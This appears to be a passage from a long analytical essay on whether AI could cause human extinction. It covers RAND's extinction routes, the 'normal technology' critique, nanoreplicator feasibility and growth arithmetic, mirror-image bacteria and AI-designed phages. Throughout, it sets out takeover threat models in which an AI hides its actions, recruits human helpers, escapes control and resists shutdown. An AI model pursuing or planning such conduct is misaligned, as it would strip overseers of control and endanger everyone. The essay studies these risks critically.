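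- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary carbon dioxide would not be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

The geoengineering result fits poorly with the study's reputation for scepticism. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers call geoengineering "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but say it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. They also considered combined attacks. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered.

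Vermeer's team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes shutting down AI development to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would all help whether or not the threat came from AI.

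The three routes did not include molecular nanotechnology. Vermeer mentions it only as something that other people say a superintelligence would use, and describes the routes his team chose as threats "commonly perceived as existential risks". Choosing such threats was a reasonable way to keep the study manageable, and it let the team work with known quantities such as warheads and tonnes of gas. But the results are therefore no evidence against the nanobot scenario, in which replicators would seek out the isolated survivors on whom the pathogen analysis depends.

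*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, argues that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that people already know. It also objects to extinction as the standard of success, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. On that ratio, an attacker would need to kill only about 0.01 percent of a population to gain control, and could decide later what to do with the rest.

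This is a strong reply if the question is takeover. If eight hundred thousand people survived, scattered across the world's most remote valleys, humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors would not be in control. An AI that ruled people instead of killing them would also not need to meet two of Vermeer's four requirements, because it would not have to seek extinction and could keep humans to maintain it.

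But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the threat of more bombing was believable because everyone could see the bombers. An AI would need some comparable means of coercion. One reader of the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, and was told that whoever controls a population can order some people to kill others. That explains how an AI might carry out the killing once it had control. Sceptics of a different kind have looked most closely at how it would get control in the first place.

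### AI as a normal technology

Sceptical arguments have mostly appeared in blog posts and interviews, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that developed them rigorously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offered a much fuller account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably remain a tool that people can control and will transform society over decades. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

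Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Like the member of the reading group on Bostrom's book who credited human capabilities to accumulated culture, they think people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to better brains. In that sense, people today would look superintelligent to their distant ancestors. They argue that an AI that was better at reasoning would likewise gain power only through access to money, machines and authority, which people can restrict. They recommend doing this with ordinary engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the permissions it needs.

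They also question how far AI can surpass people at the skills a takeover would require. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events, because much of the uncertainty lies in the events themselves. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Either prediction could be wrong, but a scenario in which an AI out-plans every government assumes that both are.

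The other half of the argument is that technology spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a product, and both from getting people to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Before anyone let an AI run something important, it would normally have to prove itself in less important work, and an AI that interpreted its instructions with as little common sense as the hypothetical paperclip maker would fail there.

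That works well against clumsy AIs but less well against the patient ones in Karnofsky's scenario, which would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle with better testing and monitoring. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether developers can do so in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, they would strengthen defences against hacking and biological attack, whoever the attacker is. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because a plan built on one takeover story might concentrate power in those companies, and a single failure there could then affect everyone. RAND also studies preparation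 for a loss of control in its own right, as in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), so planning for failure does not require a sceptical view of AI.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for *Asterisk* magazine with members of the *AI 2027* team, looking for points of agreement. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. This narrows the dispute considerably, because the normal-technology view is largely a forecast about which AIs people will build and how soon they will rely on them. It does not rule out a takeover by a sufficiently capable AI.

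Nielsen thinks the forecast is too optimistic. He agrees that institutions usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and cites the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. For every failure such as leaded petrol, he says, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame. But institutions can only adapt if dangers grow slowly enough. Admiral William Leahy, one of President Truman's most senior military advisers, told Truman that he spoke as an expert in explosives and that the atomic bomb would never go off.

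Events in 2026 give Nielsen's worry more force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September that models were developing faster than people could anticipate and becoming superhuman in many capabilities. Altman has a commercial interest in describing them this way, but few people would now describe them as programs that only talk. The same article cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which judged that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

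Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to advance faster than people put them to use, so rapid progress does not by itself refute their argument. A model can improve enormously in a year while hospitals and power companies go on using equipment from the 1990s. Their argument is weaker where an AI does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Slow adoption limits what people hand over to AI, but it does much less to limit what an AI could steal, because an AI that breaks into a power company's computers needs no contract with the company. AI developers can also use a new model in their own research the day it finishes training.

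## Can such machines be built?

Slow adoption would not hold back a machine that copied itself from air and sunlight. Whether anyone could build such a machine is a question for chemists and engineers, but people who disagree about the answer often have different machines in mind. At least three claims need separate judgement:

- Someone could build a replicator that outdoes bacteria, perhaps because it is tougher or has no natural enemies.
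- Someone could build a general-purpose nanofactory.
- Someone could build one or the other out of diamondoid.

A failed experiment on diamond is evidence against the claim about diamondoid. It is much weaker evidence against nanofactories in general, because most materials are not diamondoid, and it has almost no bearing on whether something could outdo bacteria. Similarly, building a nanofactory would not by itself show that something could outdo bacteria. A nanofactory that ran on purified chemicals and mains electricity would be remarkable, but it could not work outdoors, and neither could the factory parts that Phoenix and Drexler described in 2004.

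The scenario in *AGI Ruin* assumes nearly everything at once, because its "diamondoid bacteria" also have to survive outdoors. Yudkowsky has since loosened the description, writing in 2023 that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people worry that there is no known way to assemble diamond mechanically. Ordinary bacteria are also full of covalent bonds, so he presumably means strong bonds where cells rely on weak ones.

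Drexler wanted stiff materials such as diamond because a stiff arm puts a molecule in the same place every time. A machine made of less stiff materials would miss more often and need constant repair, as cells do, and it would probably share many of cells' limits.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of molecular nanotechnology was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. He set out his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in Scientific American. The text just below the title gave "never" as the "simple answer" to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive.

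Smalley thought a machine that built things atom by atom would need a separate finger to control each atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place. The phrases "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" were already in use in 1997, when someone interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* named these as the two main problems with universal assemblers.

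Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied later in 2001. They pointed out that many reactions need only two reactants, so a machine could fix one to a surface and hold the other on a single tip. They accepted that some reactions would have a sticky-finger problem but saw no reason to think all would. Their best example was the ribosome, which has neither problem and could not work if both were fundamental.

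Two years later, *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters in which Drexler and Smalley debated the matter, introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler complained that "Smalley fingers" appeared in no one's proposals, including his own. He had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no fingers to hold them.

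Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked what liquid it would work in. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. A nanobot that worked in water would therefore have many of the weaknesses of living things, while a dry one would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

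Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a combination of reactants gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another combination. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but seldom the desired one, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

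Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes show that precise assembly at this scale is possible. But ribosomes are weaker support for a dry nanofactory, because the proteins they make need the surrounding water to fold. Smalley had shown that he knew of no suitable dry chemistry, which is weak evidence that such a factory could never be built. Only calculation and experiment could show how many suitable reactions there were. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed or error rates of such systems.

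### Surviving outdoors

In 2023 the blogger bhauth argued against nanobots, citing problems with materials, water and energy. These problems are harder for a replicator in the wild than for a desktop factory, because the factory's owner can supply clean ingredients and protect it from the weather.

Water is a problem for dry machines because the tips that place atoms must be highly reactive, and would bond with water vapour or oxygen as readily as with their targets. The best solution is to seal the working parts in a shell and admit only chosen molecules. Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell does this with rotors that pick out one kind of molecule and pass it through the wall. A replicator would also have to build a second sealed shell, with working parts inside, without letting air in. This seems physically possible, but no experiment has come close to achieving it.

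The elements a replicator needs may be scarce in its surroundings. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) compared the ingredients of three of Drexler's published designs with what the environment contains. ("Ecophagy" means the eating of ecosystems.) Two of the designs are more than half silicon by weight, and the air contains almost none. The designs also need sulphur, which is scarce enough in living things and rock to make copying up to 41 times slower.

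The remaining design, a device for fine positioning, is about 91 percent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, all of which a machine could get from the air. Freitas thought that building a whole replicator almost entirely from these four elements was theoretically possible but very difficult. Yudkowsky's airborne machines would have to be built this way.

The energy objection is about how much power a replicator needs and how much heat it gives off. Power and heat would hardly affect the first few machines, but they matter a great deal once there are enough machines to threaten the biosphere.

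### Placing a pair of carbon atoms

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to turn Drexler's proposal into a working system. The group planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures, get many tools working in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. It expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It had much less money than it wanted, and nearly all its publications were theoretical.

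One paper, by Mann and colleagues, simulated a very simple operation, in which a tool places two bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraws. The tool was a small diamondoid cage with two germanium atoms at its corners, and the carbon pair was attached to these. Lowering the pair onto the surface was easy, because the new bonds released about 3 electronvolts of energy. (An electronvolt is a convenient unit for single chemical bonds, which typically take a few of them to break.)

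Withdrawing the tool was harder. It could hold the carbon pair only by bonding to it, so it had to break those bonds without breaking the new ones to the diamond. The simulations suggested that pulling the pair back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. When Mann and colleagues simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four of five attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. This is a sticky-finger problem of the sort Smalley had described. The tools also tended to fuse with one another or strip hydrogen atoms from their neighbours, which would make it hard to run many of them side by side.

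A later paper from the collaboration called this analysis too simple and claimed that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. Such a large change is a reason to distrust both results. The motion depends on small energy differences, and these simulations must approximate the behaviour of electrons, so an experiment would have been more informative.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team in the collaboration. He had criticised the proposals in a written debate in 2004, calling even the basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible", but he thought the research was worth doing. The work began in 2008. After ten months of working with diamond, his team had only a few blurred images of the surface, and they would have needed a clear one to tell whether a carbon pair had been placed there.

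The main problem was the microscope's tip, which must end in a known arrangement of atoms. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape, Moriarty's team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. The team changed to silicon and used mechanical force to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth. This is real mechanosynthesis, although it doesn't build anything.

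The collaboration wound down in the early 2010s. Its failure shows that diamond was a bad first material to try with the microscopes of the time, but it is weaker evidence about whether diamond machinery could work if it were made another way.

### New results on silicon

Research on mechanosynthesis has revived since then. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) described a way around the problem of not knowing the tip's structure. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp metal tip moves over a flat sample. In the inverted version, the probe has a flat silicon end and the sample carries tall molecules of known structure. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe and can then react with it. The experimenters used this method to remove hydrogen atoms from the probe reproducibly.

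A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, used the method to place carbon in 2026. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface where they wanted the carbon to go. They then brought up a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, let the carbon bond to the silicon, and pulled away. The molecule is a diamondoid cage with a germanium atom holding the carbon, and it resembles the tool that Mann and colleagues had simulated.

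Cowie and colleagues put the carbon pair in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They also arranged nine pairs in an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to the first. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and the four-atom chains are a small step toward doing so.

The company's companion experiments show how much depends on the design of the tool. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same germanium tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. By their calculations, breaking the germanium-carbon bond takes 5.21 electronvolts and breaking the new silicon-carbon bond takes 5.18, so it is not surprising that the tool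 left its carbon behind in only about half the attempts. They then made a tool with a carbon atom in place of the germanium, which holds the pair more tightly, and it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

These results weaken Smalley's objection because they show that chemists can adjust stickiness. The germanium tool releases reliably on a well-prepared surface, and the carbon tool binds reliably when the aim is to remove an atom. But the results add only a few entries to Smalley's short list. The evidence also comes from preprints by a company with an interest in the technology. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, and the researchers identified the products by comparing microscope images with simulations.

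These experiments are a long way from a replicator. Both teams worked in a very high vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with tool molecules made by ordinary chemistry. Each tool delivers one pair of carbon atoms and is then used up. To make a transfer, Cowie and colleagues moved the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each step. The X contains 18 carbon atoms. Freitas estimated that the simplest self-sufficient assembler would contain about 70 million atoms and that its arms would have to perform about a million operations a second.

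Errors would also accumulate. Cowie and colleagues built a pair of four-atom chains in four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, which give about a 70 percent chance of completing all four without a mistake. At 93 percent per transfer, a sequence of 100 would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. For an even chance of placing 70 million atoms without any mistake, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million. A real design could tolerate some errors and correct others, but it would still need a much lower error rate than has been achieved so far. Blue and colleagues picked up stray silicon atoms, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

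Chemists have also made progress in water. They have built a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule and sets it down a short distance away. Others have folded DNA into boxes, flasks and a device that attacked tumours in mice. These results fit the early part of Drexler's route, which starts with soft machines in liquid. It is still unclear how soft machines would build hard, dry ones, since a wobbly protein arm would have to make the same delicate transfer that the Ottawa researchers make with a computer-controlled microscope.

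### How fast replicators could grow

If a replicator did work outdoors, it would need relatively few doublings to reach a global scale. Suppose the first one weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, which is about right for a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, and the population doubles every hour. All living things contain about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon. To match that weight, the population must grow by a factor of 5.5 × 10²⁹, which takes about 99 doublings, or a little over four days.

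Collecting the energy would take longer. Making a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide requires at least 33 million joules, so 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg would require about 1.8 × 10²² joules. Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ joules a second. The replicators would need all of that sunlight for two days if they wasted none, or for about three weeks at 10 percent efficiency. Each doubling uses as much energy as all the earlier ones combined, so the last one alone would take more than a day even at perfect efficiency, and the population could not keep doubling every hour to the end.

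Ordinary solar panels exceed ten percent efficiency, so the figure is not absurd, but it is far higher than what living things achieve. Freitas's estimate of plant growth implies that plants store only about 0.15 percent of the sunlight that reaches the surface.

Freitas's own calculations give a range of times because he considered several kinds of replicator and assumed much more wasted energy. He considered 100 million joules per kilogram, three times the minimum, a realistic amount of energy for building diamond-like machinery.

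| What the replicators do | Main assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Match the carbon in living things | Doubling every hour, with unlimited energy | 4 days |
| Match the carbon in living things | 10 percent of all sunlight, no other waste | 3 weeks |
| Darken the sky (Freitas) | Airborne machines that copy themselves in about 46 minutes | 2 days |
| Use up the carbon in the air (Freitas) | The same machines, after the sky is dark | A further 72 days |
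| Consume the biosphere (Freitas) | Warming kept to about 4°C | 20 months |
| Match the weight of the biosphere (Freitas) | Machines on land, using sunlight and rock | 2.6 years |

The airborne machines' population growth slows abruptly once they cover the sky, because they shade one another and extra machines collect no extra sunlight. The population then adds the same weight every second instead of growing exponentially. Wind speed also limits how fast the machines spread. Replicators drifting at 10 metres a second from a single release point would need about a month to reach the whole world, although 10,000 well-spaced release points would cut this to six hours.

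The problem for replicators that eat the biosphere is waste heat. They would burn plants and animals for fuel, and near the end they would release enough heat to warm the Earth's surface. Freitas's 20 months is the time for an attack that tries to stay hidden by limiting this warming to 4°C, which he chose as roughly the amount that climate scientists would notice at once. A less cautious attack could go faster. His formula gives about seven months if the average surface temperature reaches 27°C, and about three weeks if it reaches the boiling point of water, although by then the heat would be destroying the replicators' food.

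Yudkowsky and Soares take a three-day figure from this paper in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the figure combines two of these scenarios. The machines that darken the sky in two days get their raw material from the air. Plants would die without light, but the replicators would not have used them as raw material.

Freitas had accepted Drexler's cautious assumption that a single radiation hit would disable a machine, so most of the weight of his airborne replicators was shielding against ultraviolet light. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say this assumption was false, which is why their own range starts as low as three hours.

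The correction makes a large difference for the airborne machines. Freitas's shield is about 215 nanometres thick around a core with a radius of 59 nanometres, so the core is only about 1 percent of the volume. Without the shield, the machines would darken the sky in about eleven hours by his formulas, instead of two days. But thinner shielding does not reduce the energy needed to make each kilogram of machine. Replicators that built themselves from carbon dioxide would still need at least two days of the world's sunlight to match the carbon in living things, so they could not do it in three hours. Replicators that ate the biosphere could finish in three hours without boiling the oceans' surface only if they wasted less than a hundredth as much energy as Freitas assumed. He wrote that no known design could come close to that efficiency.

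These limits apply to consuming the biosphere, but an AI that wanted only to kill people would need far fewer machines. One gram of replicators for each of eight billion people would weigh 8,000 tonnes. A single replicator could multiply to that weight in 73 doublings, or about three days at one doubling an hour. At Freitas's rate, all the machines together would use less energy than sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface in a hundredth of a second. Neither the supply of sunlight nor waste heat would prevent this, so the scenario depends almost entirely on whether something could build the first of the replicators Yudkowsky describes.

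### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have recently taken seriously the danger of mirror-image bacteria, replicators that would need no diamond or other exotic material. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. None exists in nature, and nobody has made one.

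In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of natural ones. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror-image cells themselves. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to reversed ones. The viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might fail to control mirror-image bacteria for the same reason. The group thought mirror-image bacteria could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. They expected making one to take at least another decade, and recommended that researchers not try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

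The debate in 2025 was mostly about how much other research to restrict. Individual mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and they cannot reproduce. Chemists working on them do not want to lose that research to a ban on organisms that are still far off. The danger is also uncertain, since a mirror-image bacterium might find little it could eat, and nobody can test how well it would spread without making one.

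A mirror-image bacterium's only advantage over natural bacteria would be having fewer natural enemies. It would not grow faster, and it could not build a power plant or repair an AI's computers. Still, that advantage is enough to make the claim about replicators credible to people who know the field well, some of whom gave up their own research because of it. Nanofactories have no comparable support. A mirror-image bacterium would use mirrored versions of reactions that cells already perform, while a nanofactory would need reactions that chemists have only begun to try, a few atoms at a time.

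## How much experiment would an AI need?

Chemists found the few reliable reactions for placing carbon by trial and error, one pair of atoms at a time. A superintelligence might find more of them much faster, depending on how much of the work is thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it mostly thinking, and write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they "don't expect the experimentation and testing phase has to be all that long". On that view, an AI might have working machines within weeks. Their critics expect experiments to limit the speed of the work however clever the designer is, so that an AI would need laboratories, staff and probably years.

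### Why critics expect slow progress

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023), a forum post, grants that a superintelligence could learn far more than people from the same data, but argues that nobody has collected the data it would need. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has tested the parts of a nanomachine like this, and measurements of other things may not reveal how new molecules behave.

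An AI could try to simulate nanobots instead of experimenting on them, but exact simulation quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms extremely well, but electrons affect one another, so a full description has to cover every combination of their positions. If each of an electron's three coordinates can take ten values, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers. Describing the 12 electrons in a pair of carbon atoms would take 10³⁶ numbers, far more than all the world's computers could store.

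Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, tracks how densely the electrons are spread at each point instead of where each one is. It can handle hundreds of atoms, but nobody knows the exact form of one term in its equations, so chemists estimate it. Small errors can matter a lot. In the 2026 experiments on bare silicon, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by only 0.03 electronvolts, less than the error of about 0.04 that chemists usually allow in a calculation they call accurate.

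One commenter on the post replied that an AI would need compute-intensive simulations only for basic parts. Once it understood a part, it could treat that part as a unit, as circuit designers do with transistors, and save an enormous amount of computing. But engineers fit their simple models of transistors to measurements of real ones, so somebody still has to make the part and test it.

Experiments also fail in ways that a simulation of the molecules would not predict. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2023) gives the example of the Nanofactory Collaboration's trouble with imaging diamond, and adds that much of practical engineering is working out what went wrong last time. The cause might be a colleague who keeps contaminating the samples, but an AI that saw only the results might blame its own design.

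People also have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. titotal argues that an AI working in secret would either have to rely on people, and so work at human speed, or replace them with a specialised automated laboratory, which people would first have to build, probably over more than a few years.

titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the rate of research in 2023, if they were possible at all. That guess now looks less secure, because one of the reasons for it was that placing a single carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard. Cowie and colleagues have since done it reliably, though on silicon instead of diamond.

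### What better thinking could save

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, making it only two and a half times as fast, and no car could cut it below an hour because the time in the shop would stay the same.

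But they argue that a clever enough AI could also spend less time on experiments. It might realise that old results already answer its question, or think of a quicker test. It could run many rough tests at once instead of one careful one, or combine several in a single experiment and separate the results afterwards. It might even skip the test by building a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right. Engineers already adapt in this way when trials are expensive. Builders of space probes check everything in advance, whereas programmers constantly try things that don't quite work.

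Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can speed up a slow step once they concentrate on it, but weaker evidence for a short testing phase, because the project still took 13 years, much of which went into developing the better methods.

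They also discuss Einstein's theory of gravity, which was not tested on new data for eight years, until the solar eclipse of 1919. They say careful thinkers already knew the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He found the right value in 1915 by improving the theory, without new measurements of starlight. So thought did replace an experiment, but it took one of the best physicists in history four years to correct his error.

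Gravity is well suited to pure thought because one law covers everything. Chemists also know the laws they need, but they have to apply them to a vast number of different molecules. A commenter on the nanobot post quotes Drexler's point, from his later book *Radical Abundance*, that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks.

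The commenter saw this as encouraging for an AI, because engineers build reliable bridges anyway by making them stronger than necessary. A molecular designer could leave a similar margin by using only reactions in which the desired product is strongly favoured, but this would make Smalley's short list of reliable reactions even shorter.

### Kokotajlo and titotal

In a forum comment on titotal's post of 29 September 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories within our lifetimes. He asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought they would probably have better ways to take over.

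Kokotajlo split the problem into parts, and titotal answered most of them the next day:

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Is a replicator better than existing life possible in some material? | 95% | Above 95% |
| If it is possible, could a galaxy of superintelligences build it in a million years? | "Of course" | Almost certainly |
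| Could a million superintelligences build one in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed most about diamondoid. titotal thought that one unworkable step would ruin the whole process, and that simulations had already found possible failures, such as tools sticking together. This mattered less because Kokotajlo gave only about a 5 percent chance that a future nanofactory would be made of diamondoid. He thought that even if diamondoid were the best material in theory, a good enough material would take far less work to develop.

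They also agree less about other materials than it appears from their numbers. Kokotajlo meant a general-purpose, programmable factory, dramatically more impressive than ordinary life. titotal meant something that copies itself and is more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how much more impressive it could be. A mirror-image bacterium might fit titotal's description but would fall well short of Kokotajlo's.

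Kokotajlo used the imaginary galaxy to separate what is possible from what is practical. A galaxy would presumably have enough ideas, experiments and computing power, so he asked whether a solar system would too, then a planet, then a million superintelligences with a few years. Since nobody knew how much of each was necessary, he thought people should spread their guesses over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences could do many times more research than humanity had done so far, so he thought there was a fair chance that would be enough. He admitted that he had more or less made up the 50 percent figure, and thought titotal had done the same.

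Kokotajlo expected superintelligences to come up with ideas easily, but was unsure whether data or computing power would limit them. titotal expected the limit to be experiments, at least for an AI working covertly. Kokotajlo answered on 3 October that he had not assumed secrecy. He pictured the AIs having "an obedient human nation of servants" to do physical work, and thought they could then build an automated laboratory in a couple of years at most, perhaps in less than one.

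He also said that a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. titotal called this "a very wild claim" and cited Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, which Cotra had raised to 35 percent a year earlier. titotal also doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, and expected someone in the obedient nation to warn the rest of the world. Kokotajlo then asked whether titotal would accept that such a nation, if it did exist, could build impressive replicators within a few years, but got no answer.

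By this point they were discussing different scenarios. titotal's doubts apply to an AI that has to hide, like the one in *AGI Ruin*, while Kokotajlo was defending a claim about what AIs could do openly with a country's resources. Both could be right. But AIs that command an obedient country have already solved much of the problem that nanobots were supposed to solve, so Kokotajlo's 50 percent estimate lends little support to a scenario that starts with a mail-order purchase and one helper.

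### Proteins and viruses designed by AI

Protein science is the best available test of how far computing can replace experiment. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaFold 2 in his reply to the nanobot post, and said that in 2008 he had thought protein folding was the hardest step in his scenario. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict folding for proteins chosen to fold predictably, and AlphaFold 2 did much better than that in 2020.

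A computer can now often predict a protein's structure in minutes or hours, replacing months of laboratory work. But most of the time behind these predictions went into the measurements that AlphaFold 2 learned from. AlphaFold 2 is also still unreliable for some parts of proteins, such as long loops. A commenter warned that such errors would accumulate in a design that had to work the first time.

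AI has made designing new proteins faster too. Researchers used to test thousands of candidates to find a few that would stick to a particular target. With recent AI tools, they often need to test only dozens, though they still have to make the proteins and check them.

Whole genomes are harder to design because their genes have to work together. McCarty writes in *AI-Designed Phages* that there was little evidence AI could design a working one before September 2025, when a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released its results on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the work the following August as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI models trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text. Their template was ΦX174, a well-studied phage that has 11 genes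 and is harmless to people. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, they left viruses that could harm people out of the training data.

The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers filtered these by computer, made nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses, a success rate of about 5 percent. Some of the 16 grew about as fast as natural relatives. A mixture of the new phages also quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, but a mixture of similar natural phages could not.

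Both design and testing took substantial work. King and colleagues had to build their own gene-finding software, because none of six standard programs could find all 11 genes in ΦX174, and develop a way to test designs in large numbers. Once they had it, testing was "actually quite simple", Brian Hie, who led the team, told IFLScience, although the model "still definitely hallucinates". CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, expects testing to become the bigger obstacle for longer genomes, because the number of designs that researchers must build and screen rises much faster than the cost of computing.

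Whether a 5 percent success rate is good enough depends on whether the AI can test parts separately. Suppose a nanomachine needs ten new parts, and each design for a part has a 1 in 20 chance of working. The chance that all ten work on the first try is about one in ten trillion. But if the AI can test each part separately, 60 designs per part, or 600 in total, will usually include one that works for each. This supports both the critics' claim that nobody could succeed in one attempt and Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that an AI could finish quickly if it can run the tests in parallel.

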